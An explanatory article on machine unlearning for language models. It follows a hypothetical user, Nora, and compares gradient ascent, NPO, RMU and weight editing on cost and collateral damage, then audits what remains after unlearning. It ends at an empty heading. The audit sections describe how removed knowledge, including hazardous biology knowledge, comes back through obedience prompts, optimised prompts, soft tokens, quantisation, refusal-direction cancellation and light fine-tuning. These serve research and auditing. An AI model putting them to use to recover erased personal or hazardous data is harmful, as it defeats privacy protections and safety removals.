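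Differential privacy could help a developer argue that its model is anonymous under the EDPB's test, at least for people whose data appear only once or twice. But as Xu and colleagues point out, it limits the influence of training data and does not carry out a later request for removal. The developer would still have to delete and exclude Nora's data.

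## How does approximate unlearning work, and what does it cost?

Unlike certified removal, approximate unlearning works on language models with billions of weights, and one request can take less than an hour on a single chip. But it provides no mathematical bound, so the developer has to rely on tests.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training step, so that the model gets worse at predicting the forget set:

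θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · (average gradient over the forget set, computed at θ(t))

Suppose one of Nora's posts contains the sentence "I had my first seizure at my sister's wedding", and the model has partly memorised it. After the first eight words, the model gives "wedding" a probability of 60%. For simplicity, assume that only four words can come next and that training adjusts each word's score directly. A word's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. With a learning rate of 1, each step lowers the score of "wedding" by 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and raises every other word's score by that word's own probability.

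| Steps | wedding | house | party | funeral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 45% | 36% | 12% | 6% |
| 2 | 27% | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 71% | 13% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 3% |

Most of the probability that "wedding" loses goes to "house", because the most likely alternative gets the biggest boost. A model that had never seen the post might still give "wedding" 20%, since many people write about their sisters' weddings. Gradient ascent pushes the probability below 20% between the second and third steps, and nothing in the formula makes it stop there.

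As p falls, 1 − p approaches its maximum of 1, so the steps stay large long after the word has become unlikely. In a real model, those steps also change weights that other sentences depend on. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model starts to produce gibberish. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on profiles of 200 invented authors and then tried to make it forget two of them. Gradient ascent came closest to a retrained model at the sixth step and then got drastically worse. A developer could stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

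### Adding a retain-set term

The usual remedy is to train on other text at the same time:

L = −(loss on the forget set) + λ · (loss on the retain set)

The developer minimises L. The first term makes the model worse at predicting Nora's posts, the second keeps it good at predicting everything else, and λ sets the balance. A common variant replaces the second term with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities on retained text.

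The extra term slows each training step. In timings from *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), it added about 40% to the time per batch on a small model, GPT-2 Large. It more than doubled the time on a Llama model, partly because each batch held twice as much retained text as text to forget.

A developer can't train on all of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents again for each request, so it has to choose a sample. If it no longer has the training data, it must find a substitute or leave the term out, as Xu and colleagues note in their survey. When the term is included, it protects only what the chosen text covers.

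### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forgetting term itself. Write p for the probability that the current model gives to a text in the forget set, and p₀ for the probability that the model gave it before unlearning. The loss is:

L = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

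w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the text becomes less likely, w shrinks. If β is 1 and the probability of "wedding" has fallen from 60% to 6%, w is 0.18. At 0.6%, w is 0.02 and the model has almost stopped changing.

To see how much slower this is, let r = log(p₀/p), which measures how far the probability has fallen, and suppose that gradient ascent adds 1 to r at every step. After t steps, r = t. Under NPO, each step adds only w, which equals 2/(1 + e^(βr)). Treating the steps as continuous, this gives:

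r + (e^(βr) − 1)/β = 2t

The exponential soon dominates the left-hand side, so r grows only logarithmically with t. With β = 1, 100 steps would divide the probability by about 10⁴³ under gradient ascent and by about 200 under NPO.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same pattern for logistic regression, where the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. They don't prove this for language models, but their experiments suggest a similar pattern. When they tried to remove a tenth of the invented authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that came statistically close to a retrained model while largely preserving general performance. A moderate retain term even improved the forgetting, perhaps because it helped the model keep its normal answering style while losing the specific facts.

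NPO's weakness in Nora's case is that it initially pushes as hard on posts the model cannot recite as on the signature it may have memorised, because w starts at 1 for every text. *Simplicity Prevails* traces this problem to the comparison with the original model. Its alternative, SimNPO, drops p₀ and uses each text's own probability, adjusted for length.

### Steering internal representations

Gradient ascent and NPO both calculate their loss from the model's output, which Qiu and colleagues consider inefficient in many cases. Other methods act on the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which researchers designed to strip models of hazardous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Its loss is:

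L = average over forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer when the model processes text x, h₀(x) is the original model's activation, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the activations for the forget set towards a meaningless point, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were.

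This method is better suited to removing a topic than to removing one person's data. A post by Nora about changing her medication probably produces activations much like those of any other post about changing epilepsy medication. If the developer scrambles the activations for Nora's post, it may well scramble those for the other posts too, unless the retain set includes many similar posts.

### Editing the weights that hold the data

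If the developer knew which weights held a fact, it could change only those. Several editing methods treat certain matrices in the model as lookup tables. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by the matrix W gives a value v that represents what the model associates with that subject. In simplified form, to replace the value for Nora's key k* with a new value v*, the method calculates:

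W′ = W + (v* − W·k*) · qᵀ

It chooses q so that qᵀk* = 1 and qᵀk is close to 0 for keys the edit should not affect. Multiplying W′ by k* then gives exactly v*. For another person with key k, the result shifts by qᵀk times the same change. If qᵀk is 0.3 because the model represents that person similarly to Nora, 30% of Nora's edit also applies to them.

To make an edit, the developer also has to decide what the model should associate with Nora instead, and find the right weights to change. Current methods are bad at finding them. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting the details of synthetic people in chosen weights of two Olmo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They did this by letting those details update only the chosen weights during training. They then measured how well each unlearning method's changes picked out those weights, where 0.5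 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest of the existing methods, with 0.515. The two methods that try to locate the data before changing anything did no better. When the team gave a version of gradient ascent the data's location, it scored 0.915, with about as much forgetting as SimNPO and less damage. So editing could work well if developers could find the data. But Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store anything in such a confined place, and the evidence on how widely recitation is spread suggests that no small set of weights is dedicated to Nora's signature.

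### Removing data or avoiding the subject

Ren and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression. Gradient ascent and NPO aim at removal, since they try to reverse what the model learned from particular text. Refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about Nora, clearly aims at suppression. So does counterfactual training, which teaches the model something false about her. RMU is harder to classify, because it disrupts how the model processes a subject without targeting what the model stores.

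An unlearning method doesn't always have its intended effect. In the example above, gradient ascent made "wedding" unlikely by pushing the model towards "house", which a model trained without the post would not predict.

The choice of method also affects how much other knowledge the model loses. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on questions about real public figures. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The last column shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on other subjects for each point it lost on the people it was supposed to forget.

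| Method | Accuracy on forgotten people | Accuracy on other subjects | Points lost elsewhere per point forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3% | 92.1% | |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 |
| Refusal training | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual question-and-answer pairs | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual passages | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 |

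The first three methods scored so closely that their order may not mean much. On a second model, Mistral 7B, their ratios were all between 0.45 and 0.51. The counterfactual methods did worse on both models. Ye and colleagues found that the false passages often contradicted one another, for example about where someone was born, so their gradients pulled the weights in opposite directions. Training on falsehoods also made the models invent more facts on unrelated subjects. Refusal training has a milder version of this problem, since the model starts refusing questions it should answer.

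Developers can also approximate removal without changing the large model. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use two small helper models, one trained on the unwanted data and one not. While the large model writes, the system adjusts its score for each possible next token:

adjusted score = large model's score + α · (score without the data − score with the data)

This takes extra computation for every answer, about 6% more when two helpers with 1 billion weights each assist a model with 32 billion. The large model's weights still hold whatever they held before, although the developer can then train the model to imitate the adjusted outputs. The method beat earlier ones at forgetting the invented authors but was less effective against word-for-word recitation, which is the main risk for Nora's email address.

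### The cost in computing and data

Approximate unlearning is far cheaper than retraining. In *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), unlearning on a model with 7 billion weights took about 20 minutes on two Nvidia H200 chips. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same procedure on the larger Olmo 3 model would take about three chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $6, compared with $2.75 million for retraining.

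Other timings are similar. Ye and colleagues needed about 8 minutes per person for gradient ascent and 15 for NPO. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports up to 40 minutes for the slowest method it tried and 21 seconds for one that edits the weights directly, without training.

Approximate unlearning saves compute because pretraining takes an enormous amount of it, and not because unlearning is especially efficient. The model in *How Hard Can It Be?* had learned the data in a 20-minute fine-tuning run on one chip, and unlearning it took twice as many chip-hours as that run. For small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) found that approximate methods used only 10 to 100 times less compute than retraining.

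These figures also leave out most of the work. A developer has to try different learning rates and values of λ and test the model after each attempt, and this labour will cost far more than $6.

The developer also has to assemble the forget set. If Nora wants the model to forget her forty posts, the developer must run the unlearning before erasing the posts, as with a Newton step. If she wants the model to forget everything about her, the developer must find out what the model associates with her. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) describes a way to measure these associations so that a developer can build a forget set for one person. Across 15 models, the associations were stronger in larger models and for people with a larger presence on the web. The test covers people listed in Wikidata, a public database that is unlikely to include Nora.

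### Damage to facts about similar people

An average score on general questions can hide damage to particular people. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares unlearned models with retrained ones and finds that the unnecessary damage is concentrated on examples that the model represents similarly to the forget set. In linear regression, its simplest case, one step of gradient ascent on a record x changes the prediction for another record x′ in proportion to their overlap, x·x′. If there is no overlap, the prediction doesn't change. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the same idea by controlling, during training, how much structure two sets of knowledge shared. The more they shared, the more damage unlearning one did to the other.

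Nora's request is therefore most likely to harm other members of her forum, particularly those with similar names or histories. Boglioni and colleagues found this problem with AlphaEdit, an editing method designed to leave other facts alone. When they used it to remove information more aggressively, the model lost information about the people it was supposed to remember at almost the same rate as information about those it was supposed to forget. They also found that some methods worked less well when both groups involved the same kind of detail, so in the main test the models had to forget, for example, email addresses while keeping phone numbers. A real developer could not separate the details this way, because it would have to remove Nora's email address and keep those of people who want to be found, such as the forum's moderators.

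### When requests keep arriving

Each request starts from a model that earlier requests have damaged. Ren and colleagues calculate that if every request reduces a model's performance by 3%, 20 requests reduce it by about 45%, and they say the real loss per request is often much greater. At 3% a round, monthly unlearning would reduce performance by 31% in a year.

The losses can also compound when requests are handled in sequence. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared this with handling each request on a fresh copy of the model. For the same amount of forgetting, the sequence did more damage, and the gap widened with each request. One reason is that requests often resemble one another. If fifty forum members object one after another, each round suppresses the same common words about seizures and medication.

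Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test so far in *FIT to Forget*, processing 300 synthetic requests one at a time. The requests covered personal, copyrighted and harmful text. The table shows the models' scores afterwards on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, where guessing earns about 25%, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The comparison models were trained only on the records that the unlearned models were supposed to keep.

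| Method | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, maths | Qwen3 14B, MMLU | Qwen3 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 66% | 59% | 80% | 85% |
| Gradient ascent | 24% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 62% | 47% | 72% | 69% |
| NPO | 58% | 51% | 72% | 58% |
| NPO with retain term | 61% | 53% | 77% | 73% |
| Localised editing (PISCES) | 26% | 0% | 55% | 35% |
| FIT | 66% | 57% | 79% | 74% |

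FIT, the team's own method, skips parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, chooses a gentler or harsher algorithm for each request, and updates only the quarter of the model's layers most relevant to that request. FIT preserved the smaller model's abilities well, but the larger model still lost more than ten points in mathematics.

The exam scores don't fully measure the harm to similar records. After NPO, the smaller model still scored 58% on MMLU, but on the synthetic records it was supposed to keep, it scored 0.09 for closeness to the comparison model, where 1 is a perfect match. FIT scored 0.71.

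In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on real people the model had learned about in pretraining, which is closer to Nora's case. They tried to make a model with 3 billion weights forget 20 public figures in five batches of four. Gradient ascent reduced its general performance score from 0.497 to almost zero by the fourth batch. With NPO, the score ended higher, at 0.603, but only because the training included the same retained questions as the test. On invented authors, where this problem was smaller, five requests reduced the score from 0.667 to 0.456 with NPO and to 0.224 with gradient ascent.

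Their remedy is to keep each new update out of the way of earlier ones. After each request, the method records the main directions in which that request's text activates each layer, as the columns of a matrix V. It then removes those directions from every later gradient G:

G′ = G · (I − V·Vᵀ)

With this change, NPO ended at 0.571 on the invented authors and gradient ascent at 0.566, although both forgot somewhat less. The developer doesn't have to keep earlier objectors' text, whereas FIT compares each new request with the old ones. But each request can use up to 256 directions per layer, and some layers of this model have only 3,072, so in the worst case twelve requests would leave those layers impossible to update.

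These results depend heavily on the test. Llama 3 scored 62% on MMLU after the method from *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation* was applied to the 300 requests in *FIT to Forget*. When Belieni and colleagues tried the same method on their invented authors, the model's score fell from 0.667 to 0.040 after five requests. The models, data and settings all differed, so a developer can't assume that a published method will perform as well on its own model.

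The developer can limit the damage by handling requests together. *ICCU* (2026) treats an update for every request as impractical and assumes that developers process requests in periodic rounds. A monthly round would roughly fit the GDPR's deadline. Ren and colleagues also mention unlearning the whole accumulated forget set each time. If the developer starts from the original weights, the damage from earlier rounds doesn't build up. But it then has to keep those weights and the text of everyone who has ever objected, including Nora's forty posts, which it may have a duty to erase.

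In June 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that no commercial product claimed to use unlearning. Most studies had used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Ren and colleagues expected much larger models to create new problems with cost and method design.

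## What do audits find left in the model after unlearning?

An audit of unlearning tests whether a model still holds traces of data that a developer has tried to remove. In the simplest audit, an auditor asks the model questions about the data and counts the correct answers. Even a model that had never trained on Nora's posts would guess some answers about her correctly, so the target is the reference model's score rather than zero. If the unlearned model scores higher than that, some of the data's influence probably remains. If it scores much lower, the low score is itself a trace of the unlearning, and a stranger might infer from it that somebody asked for a removal.

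Auditors can also ask the same question many times, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may reveal a fact only occasionally. They can inspect the model's activations. They can also make a harmless change to the model, such as compressing it or training it on unrelated text, and see whether the data come back.

Building a reference model for Nora would mean retraining, which the developer wants to avoid. Researchers therefore mostly study small artificial cases in which retraining takes little compute.

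### TOFU and MUSE

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They can produce a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the remaining authors. The team had in mind a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, which is close to Nora's position.

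TOFU's main test compares how likely the model finds true and false answers to each question:

R = (average probability of five false answers) / (probability of a reworded true answer)

If the model assigns the true answer a probability of 0.4 and the false ones an average of 0.1, R is 0.25, which suggests that it has retained the fact. Rewording the true answer detects models that have only stopped producing the exact sentence they learned. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The test's p-value is called forget quality, and the best possible score is 1.

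A high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference. With two authors and 40 questions, the gap must reach about 0.30 for the test to detect it at the usual 5% level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of 0.10 is enough, so the two-author task is much easier to pass. Maini and colleagues found all four of their baseline methods weak in January 2024, but by June *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on two authors.

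MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, uses real text. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), one of its two collections is made up of BBC news articles. The other has the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and pages from a fan wiki as its retain set. MUSE measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original wording, how well the model answers questions about the forget set, and how much it still knows about the retained material. It also uses membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data.

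In both benchmarks, the model learns the forget set in a short fine-tuning run just before the unlearning. Nora's posts were scattered through a pretraining run of 5.5 trillion tokens, and more training stages followed, so a method that succeeds on a benchmark may not work in her case.

After unlearning, a correct answer about one of TOFU's invented authors does not always show that the model still has information about that author. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about the invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on up to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy then rose on questions about authors it had never encountered, so the right answers must follow patterns that a model can learn.

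### Asking in other ways

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tested six unlearning algorithms, including gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and a method that rewards false answers over true ones. They used the TOFU benchmark, the RWKU benchmark about real public figures, and a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked plain questions first, then tried five kinds of altered prompt. One told the model to play an agent that always obeys, one gave examples of related questions with answers, and one masked the key name. The other two added text or numbers that a program had optimised to draw out an answer.

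The table shows some of the results. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's reply.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unlearning, told to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Harry Potter | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, real people, refusal training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, real people, false answers preferred | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
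| Llama 3 8B, real people, gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, real people, NPO | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 7B, ten TOFU authors, NPO | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Refusal training held up worst against attempts to recover the unlearned material. A one-paragraph instruction brought back everything the training appeared to have removed, as expected of a method that only teaches the model to decline. Gradient ascent held up better, though partly because it had damaged the model. Disturbing the model's activations still raised its score from 0.27 to 0.54.

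The NPO result on real people is a different problem, since the model scored higher after unlearning than before. On a smaller model, Phi-3, all twelve unlearned versions scored higher than the original. In these cases the unlearning had failed even to hide the information, and the extra training had probably changed how the models phrased their answers.

NPO did far better on TOFU, and altered prompts barely changed its score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues think this is because researchers have the exact text that taught the model about the TOFU authors, but not the pretraining data behind its knowledge of celebrities. Nora's case falls in between, because the model learned her posts in pretraining but the developer still has them. The study used only 16 to 80 questions for TOFU and 35 for Harry Potter. It also had no reference models, so nobody can tell how much of a score like 0.26 comes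 from guessing.

An unlearned model can still reveal a fact when the question is reversed. The Harry Potter model denied that Hogwarts had a headmaster, but when asked about Albus Dumbledore, it replied that he held that post. A model might likewise stop answering questions about Nora's health and still name her when someone asks who in Galway writes about epilepsy. Unlearning in one language may also fail to carry over to others, as it did in several studies cited by Qiu and colleagues.

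Automatic scores can also miss a leak that any reader would notice. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) cites a TOFU question about the language an author writes in. After unlearning, the reply's overlap with the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, which looks like success, but the reply still contained the word "English".

### Asking many times

Most benchmarks record only the model's most likely answer, but a chatbot usually samples answers according to their probabilities. If it gives Nora's diagnosis in 1% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 128 answers contains it is 1 − 0.99^128, or about 72%.

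Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Leak@k*, using TOFU and a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated how often at least one of k answers would imply the true one.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| Reference model | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 26% | 57% | 84% |
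| NPO | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

The team concludes that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the second row of the table supports a milder conclusion. The reference model had never trained on the forgotten authors, yet it got 62% of the questions right at least once in 128 attempts. Repeated guessing works because many TOFU questions, such as those about an author's genre or a parent's job, have few plausible answers. The residue left after unlearning is therefore only the accuracy above the reference model's. For NPO, this is 31% of the original gap between the first two rows when the model answers once, and 47% when it answers 128 times. Repeated sampling does reveal more, but the increase is much smaller than in the raw figures.

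RULE, the team's own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Its 4% is the best score in the table for keeping the model from ever giving the true answer, but a poor one for matching the reference model, because a model that avoids the truth this consistently must in some sense have been steered away from it. Nora might still prefer such a model, but it suppresses the answer, and someone who compared its responses with ordinary guessing could work out which subjects the developer had treated.

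MUSE includes a similar example of guessing. A news article gave 669 as the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The reference model, trained without the article, also produced 669 within 64 attempts. Nora's email address would be a fairer test because it is much harder to guess. If it appeared even once in 128 answers, memorisation would be a more likely explanation than luck.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. When the team restricted the model to its most probable next tokens, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of answers sampled. A company can enforce this restriction on its own servers, but not on people who download the weights.

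### Looking inside the model

It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether unlearning has removed a fact or only suppressed it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught made-up facts to models from five families, then simulated a crude form of suppression by subtracting 10 from the score of each forbidden answer. This can make an answer about 22,000 times less likely without removing anything. In 12 of 45 trials, the altered model passed every output test they used.

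They also found that judging unlearning methods by how well they match a reference model on a fixed list of questions can favour the wrong methods. Models that passed this test on facts used in the unlearning still knew related facts that the researchers had held back. Their loss on the held-back facts was 2.82 units lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which makes the right answers about 17 times as likely.

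Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examined the activations instead. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a text came from the forget set. They trained one probe on the original model and one on the unlearned model, and required the two to agree. The residual knowledge is what both probes can still predict. They measure it in bits, and a probe that could always tell forget-set texts from an equal number of others would have 1 bit.

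The results below are for TOFU and a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Reference model | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The reference model in the last row is the control. It does not score well above zero, as it would if a probe could tell the forgotten authors from the others just by differences in their biographies. The rest of the column therefore probably reflects training on the forget set. Models from the Gemma and Qwen families gave similar results, with residues between 0.07 and 0.45 bits for the five unlearning methods.

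The exact numbers are less reliable than the ranking. In theory, the residual knowledge and the knowledge that unlearning removed should add up to what the original model knew, which is the same for every method. In the published figures for Llama, the sum ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU, so at least some of the estimates must be substantially wrong.

RMU's low score should also be interpreted cautiously, because the audit measures only information that the original and unlearned models share. If a text's activations always ended up at RMU's random point, it would be easy to recognise the text as something the developer had tried to remove, but the score would not reflect this.

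Still, the residual knowledge seems to matter in practice. Goel and colleagues tried to restore what the models had lost by training them on a few harmless examples and, separately, by cancelling the internal direction associated with refusing. Models with more residual knowledge were easier to restore, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for the training and 0.45 to 0.56 for the cancellation. Membership inference was a weaker predictor of how easily a model could be restored.

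The team suggests using the probes to refuse risky questions. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two probes assign to a question being about the forget set, the risk score is:

risk = ½(p₁ + p₂) · (1 − |p₁ − p₂|)

When the two probes score 0.92 and 0.85, the risk is 0.82 and the model declines to answer. When they score 0.95 and 0.17, the risk is 0.12, because the second probe no longer detects the subject. This method improved RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But the first score, p₁, comes from the original model, so the developer would have to keep running the model that Nora objected to.

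### Compressing the model

Quantisation, which developers routinely use to run models on cheaper hardware, can restore much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on the MUSE benchmark. Models unlearned with methods that also protect the retained data had on average 21% of that knowledge before quantisation and 83% after compression to 4 bits per weight.

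Those averages leave out the reference model, which also answers some of the questions. The scores for reciting the Harry Potter novels, out of 100, make the comparison clearer:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty for departing from the original | 13.0 | 75.6 |
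| NPO with retain term | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO with penalty for departing from the original | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The second and fourth of these unlearned models scored close to the reference model before compression and would have passed an ordinary test. After compression, they recited far more than the compressed reference model.

Rounding explains this result. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. A 4-bit format can store only multiples of 25, while an 8-bit format can store multiples of about 1.56. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives. This fits the experiments, in which 8-bit compression made little difference.

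Unlearning moves the weights so little because developers want to protect the rest of the model. MUSE uses a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger steps, but only in the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. NPO with a retain term then still scored zero after compression, but its score for knowledge of the retained material fell from 57.0 to 46.1.

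A test of the full-precision model is therefore not enough for Nora if the developer serves a compressed version, as many do. If the weights are public, anyone can compress them.

### Tests that supply the answer

Further training can also bring data back. Feng and colleagues recount an experiment in which RMU lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the model on only five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy to 62.4%.

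Feng and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that many tests that recover knowledge after unlearning can't show whether the knowledge was there all along, because the tests put information into the model. In their TOFU experiment, for example, training on some authors improved answers about others.

Optimised prompts can have the same effect. An earlier team had searched for a string of 100 tokens that made an unlearned model answer nearly 55% of the biology questions correctly. There are just under 1,300 questions with four options each, so an answer takes 2 bits to specify:

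1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain the answers. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the test questions until it memorised them, then optimised a prompt on that model. When they gave the prompt to the original small model, which had not been trained on the questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

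Audit results also depend on the format of the answers. With an optimised prompt, an unlearned model answered 53.9% of the questions correctly when they were multiple-choice, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answers in its own words. In another test, the unlearning method NPO appeared to reduce memorisation when the model answered multiple-choice questions but to increase it when the model wrote its answers. Developers and critics could therefore each choose the format that supports their case.

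The problem is worse with soft tokens. These are lists of numbers that an auditor feeds into the model in place of words, and adjusts until the model produces the text in question. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared how many of them it took to draw TOFU answers from three kinds of Llama 2 model:

- 2.95 on average for a model trained on TOFU
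- between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven different unlearning methods
- 3.07 for a model that had never trained on TOFU at all

The differences are no larger than chance would produce. The same technique also made models output random strings, which they cannot have memorised. One soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A soft token has room for such a string, since one for Llama 2 7B consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at ordinary precision, and 150 random characters need fewer than 1,000 bits.

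These criticisms defeat only some of the evidence for residue. They apply to the soft-token results in the six-algorithm study, and probably to the prompts that included related answers. But an instruction to obey contains no facts about Harry Potter, and neither sampling 128 answers nor rounding the model's weights adds any. The findings on repeated sampling and quantisation also include reference models, which show how much to expect from guessing. These findings are the best evidence that approximate unlearning often leaves the data in place.

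The five-example experiment is harder to judge. Most of the recovered knowledge was probably already in the model, since five retained examples can hardly contain the answers to over a thousand biology questions. But when Feng and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, further training restored much less, particularly after NPO, so some of the recovery may be a regained ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

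### What the model learned from the data

An audit can also fail if it tests only the deleted text. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a model forget a fantasy novel, then tested it on fan fiction based on the novel. The less a sentence of fan fiction resembled the novel in the model's internal representation, the less forgotten it appeared.

They then automated the idea with a program that wrote sentences the model could have learned from the forget set but that looked quite unlike it. They tested three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU). Seven common measures of forgetting gave clearly different results for the original and derived sentences in 77 of 126 cases (61.1%). The derived sentences appeared less forgotten in 68 of these cases and more forgotten in the other 9. The novel accounted for 38 of the 77, so the effect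 depends a good deal on the material.

Jia and colleagues say they study the removal of knowledge, which matters for copyright and safety, and not the deletion of particular records. That limits what their results mean for Nora. If she asked only for her posts to be removed, the unlearning hasn't failed just because the model still knows what it could have learned elsewhere. If she asked the developer to remove everything about her, a test on the forty posts would miss most of what she cares about. The study also has no reference models, so part of the difference may come from the unusual wording of the derived sentences.

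### When a certified method fails a test

An audit can also check the ε that a developer promises with certified removal. The auditor looks for some feature that appears with probability p after unlearning and q after retraining. The definition of certified removal then implies:

ε ≥ ln((p − δ)/q)

Suppose a developer certifies an ε of 1, and a feature appears in 500 of 1,000 unlearned models but only 10 of 1,000 retrained ones. The true ε is then at least about 3.9, so the certificate is wrong.

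The measurements in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* come from a test of this general type, run on classifiers of small photographs and models of Shakespeare's text. The four methods without a valid certificate often had very large values of ε, and one of them was a Hessian-based method similar to the Newton step.

Neural networks don't meet the conditions of the theorem behind the Newton step, so a Hessian-based method's failure on one does not refute the theorem. The audited version also only approximates the inverse of the Hessian, which adds an error that a proof about the exact step does not cover.

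An auditor can separate these explanations by running the same code on a simple model that does meet the conditions, such as logistic regression. If the code also fails on that model, the fault is probably in the code or, more rarely, in the proof. If it passes on the simple model but fails on the neural network, the cause is that the network doesn't meet the conditions. The distinction matters little to someone whose data remain in the model, but the developer can use it to decide what to repair.

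Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a different feature might have revealed a larger ε. The bound also describes a procedure over many random runs, not any one finished model. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that guarantees based on the randomness of training provide no inspectable evidence for a particular record.

### The four methods compared

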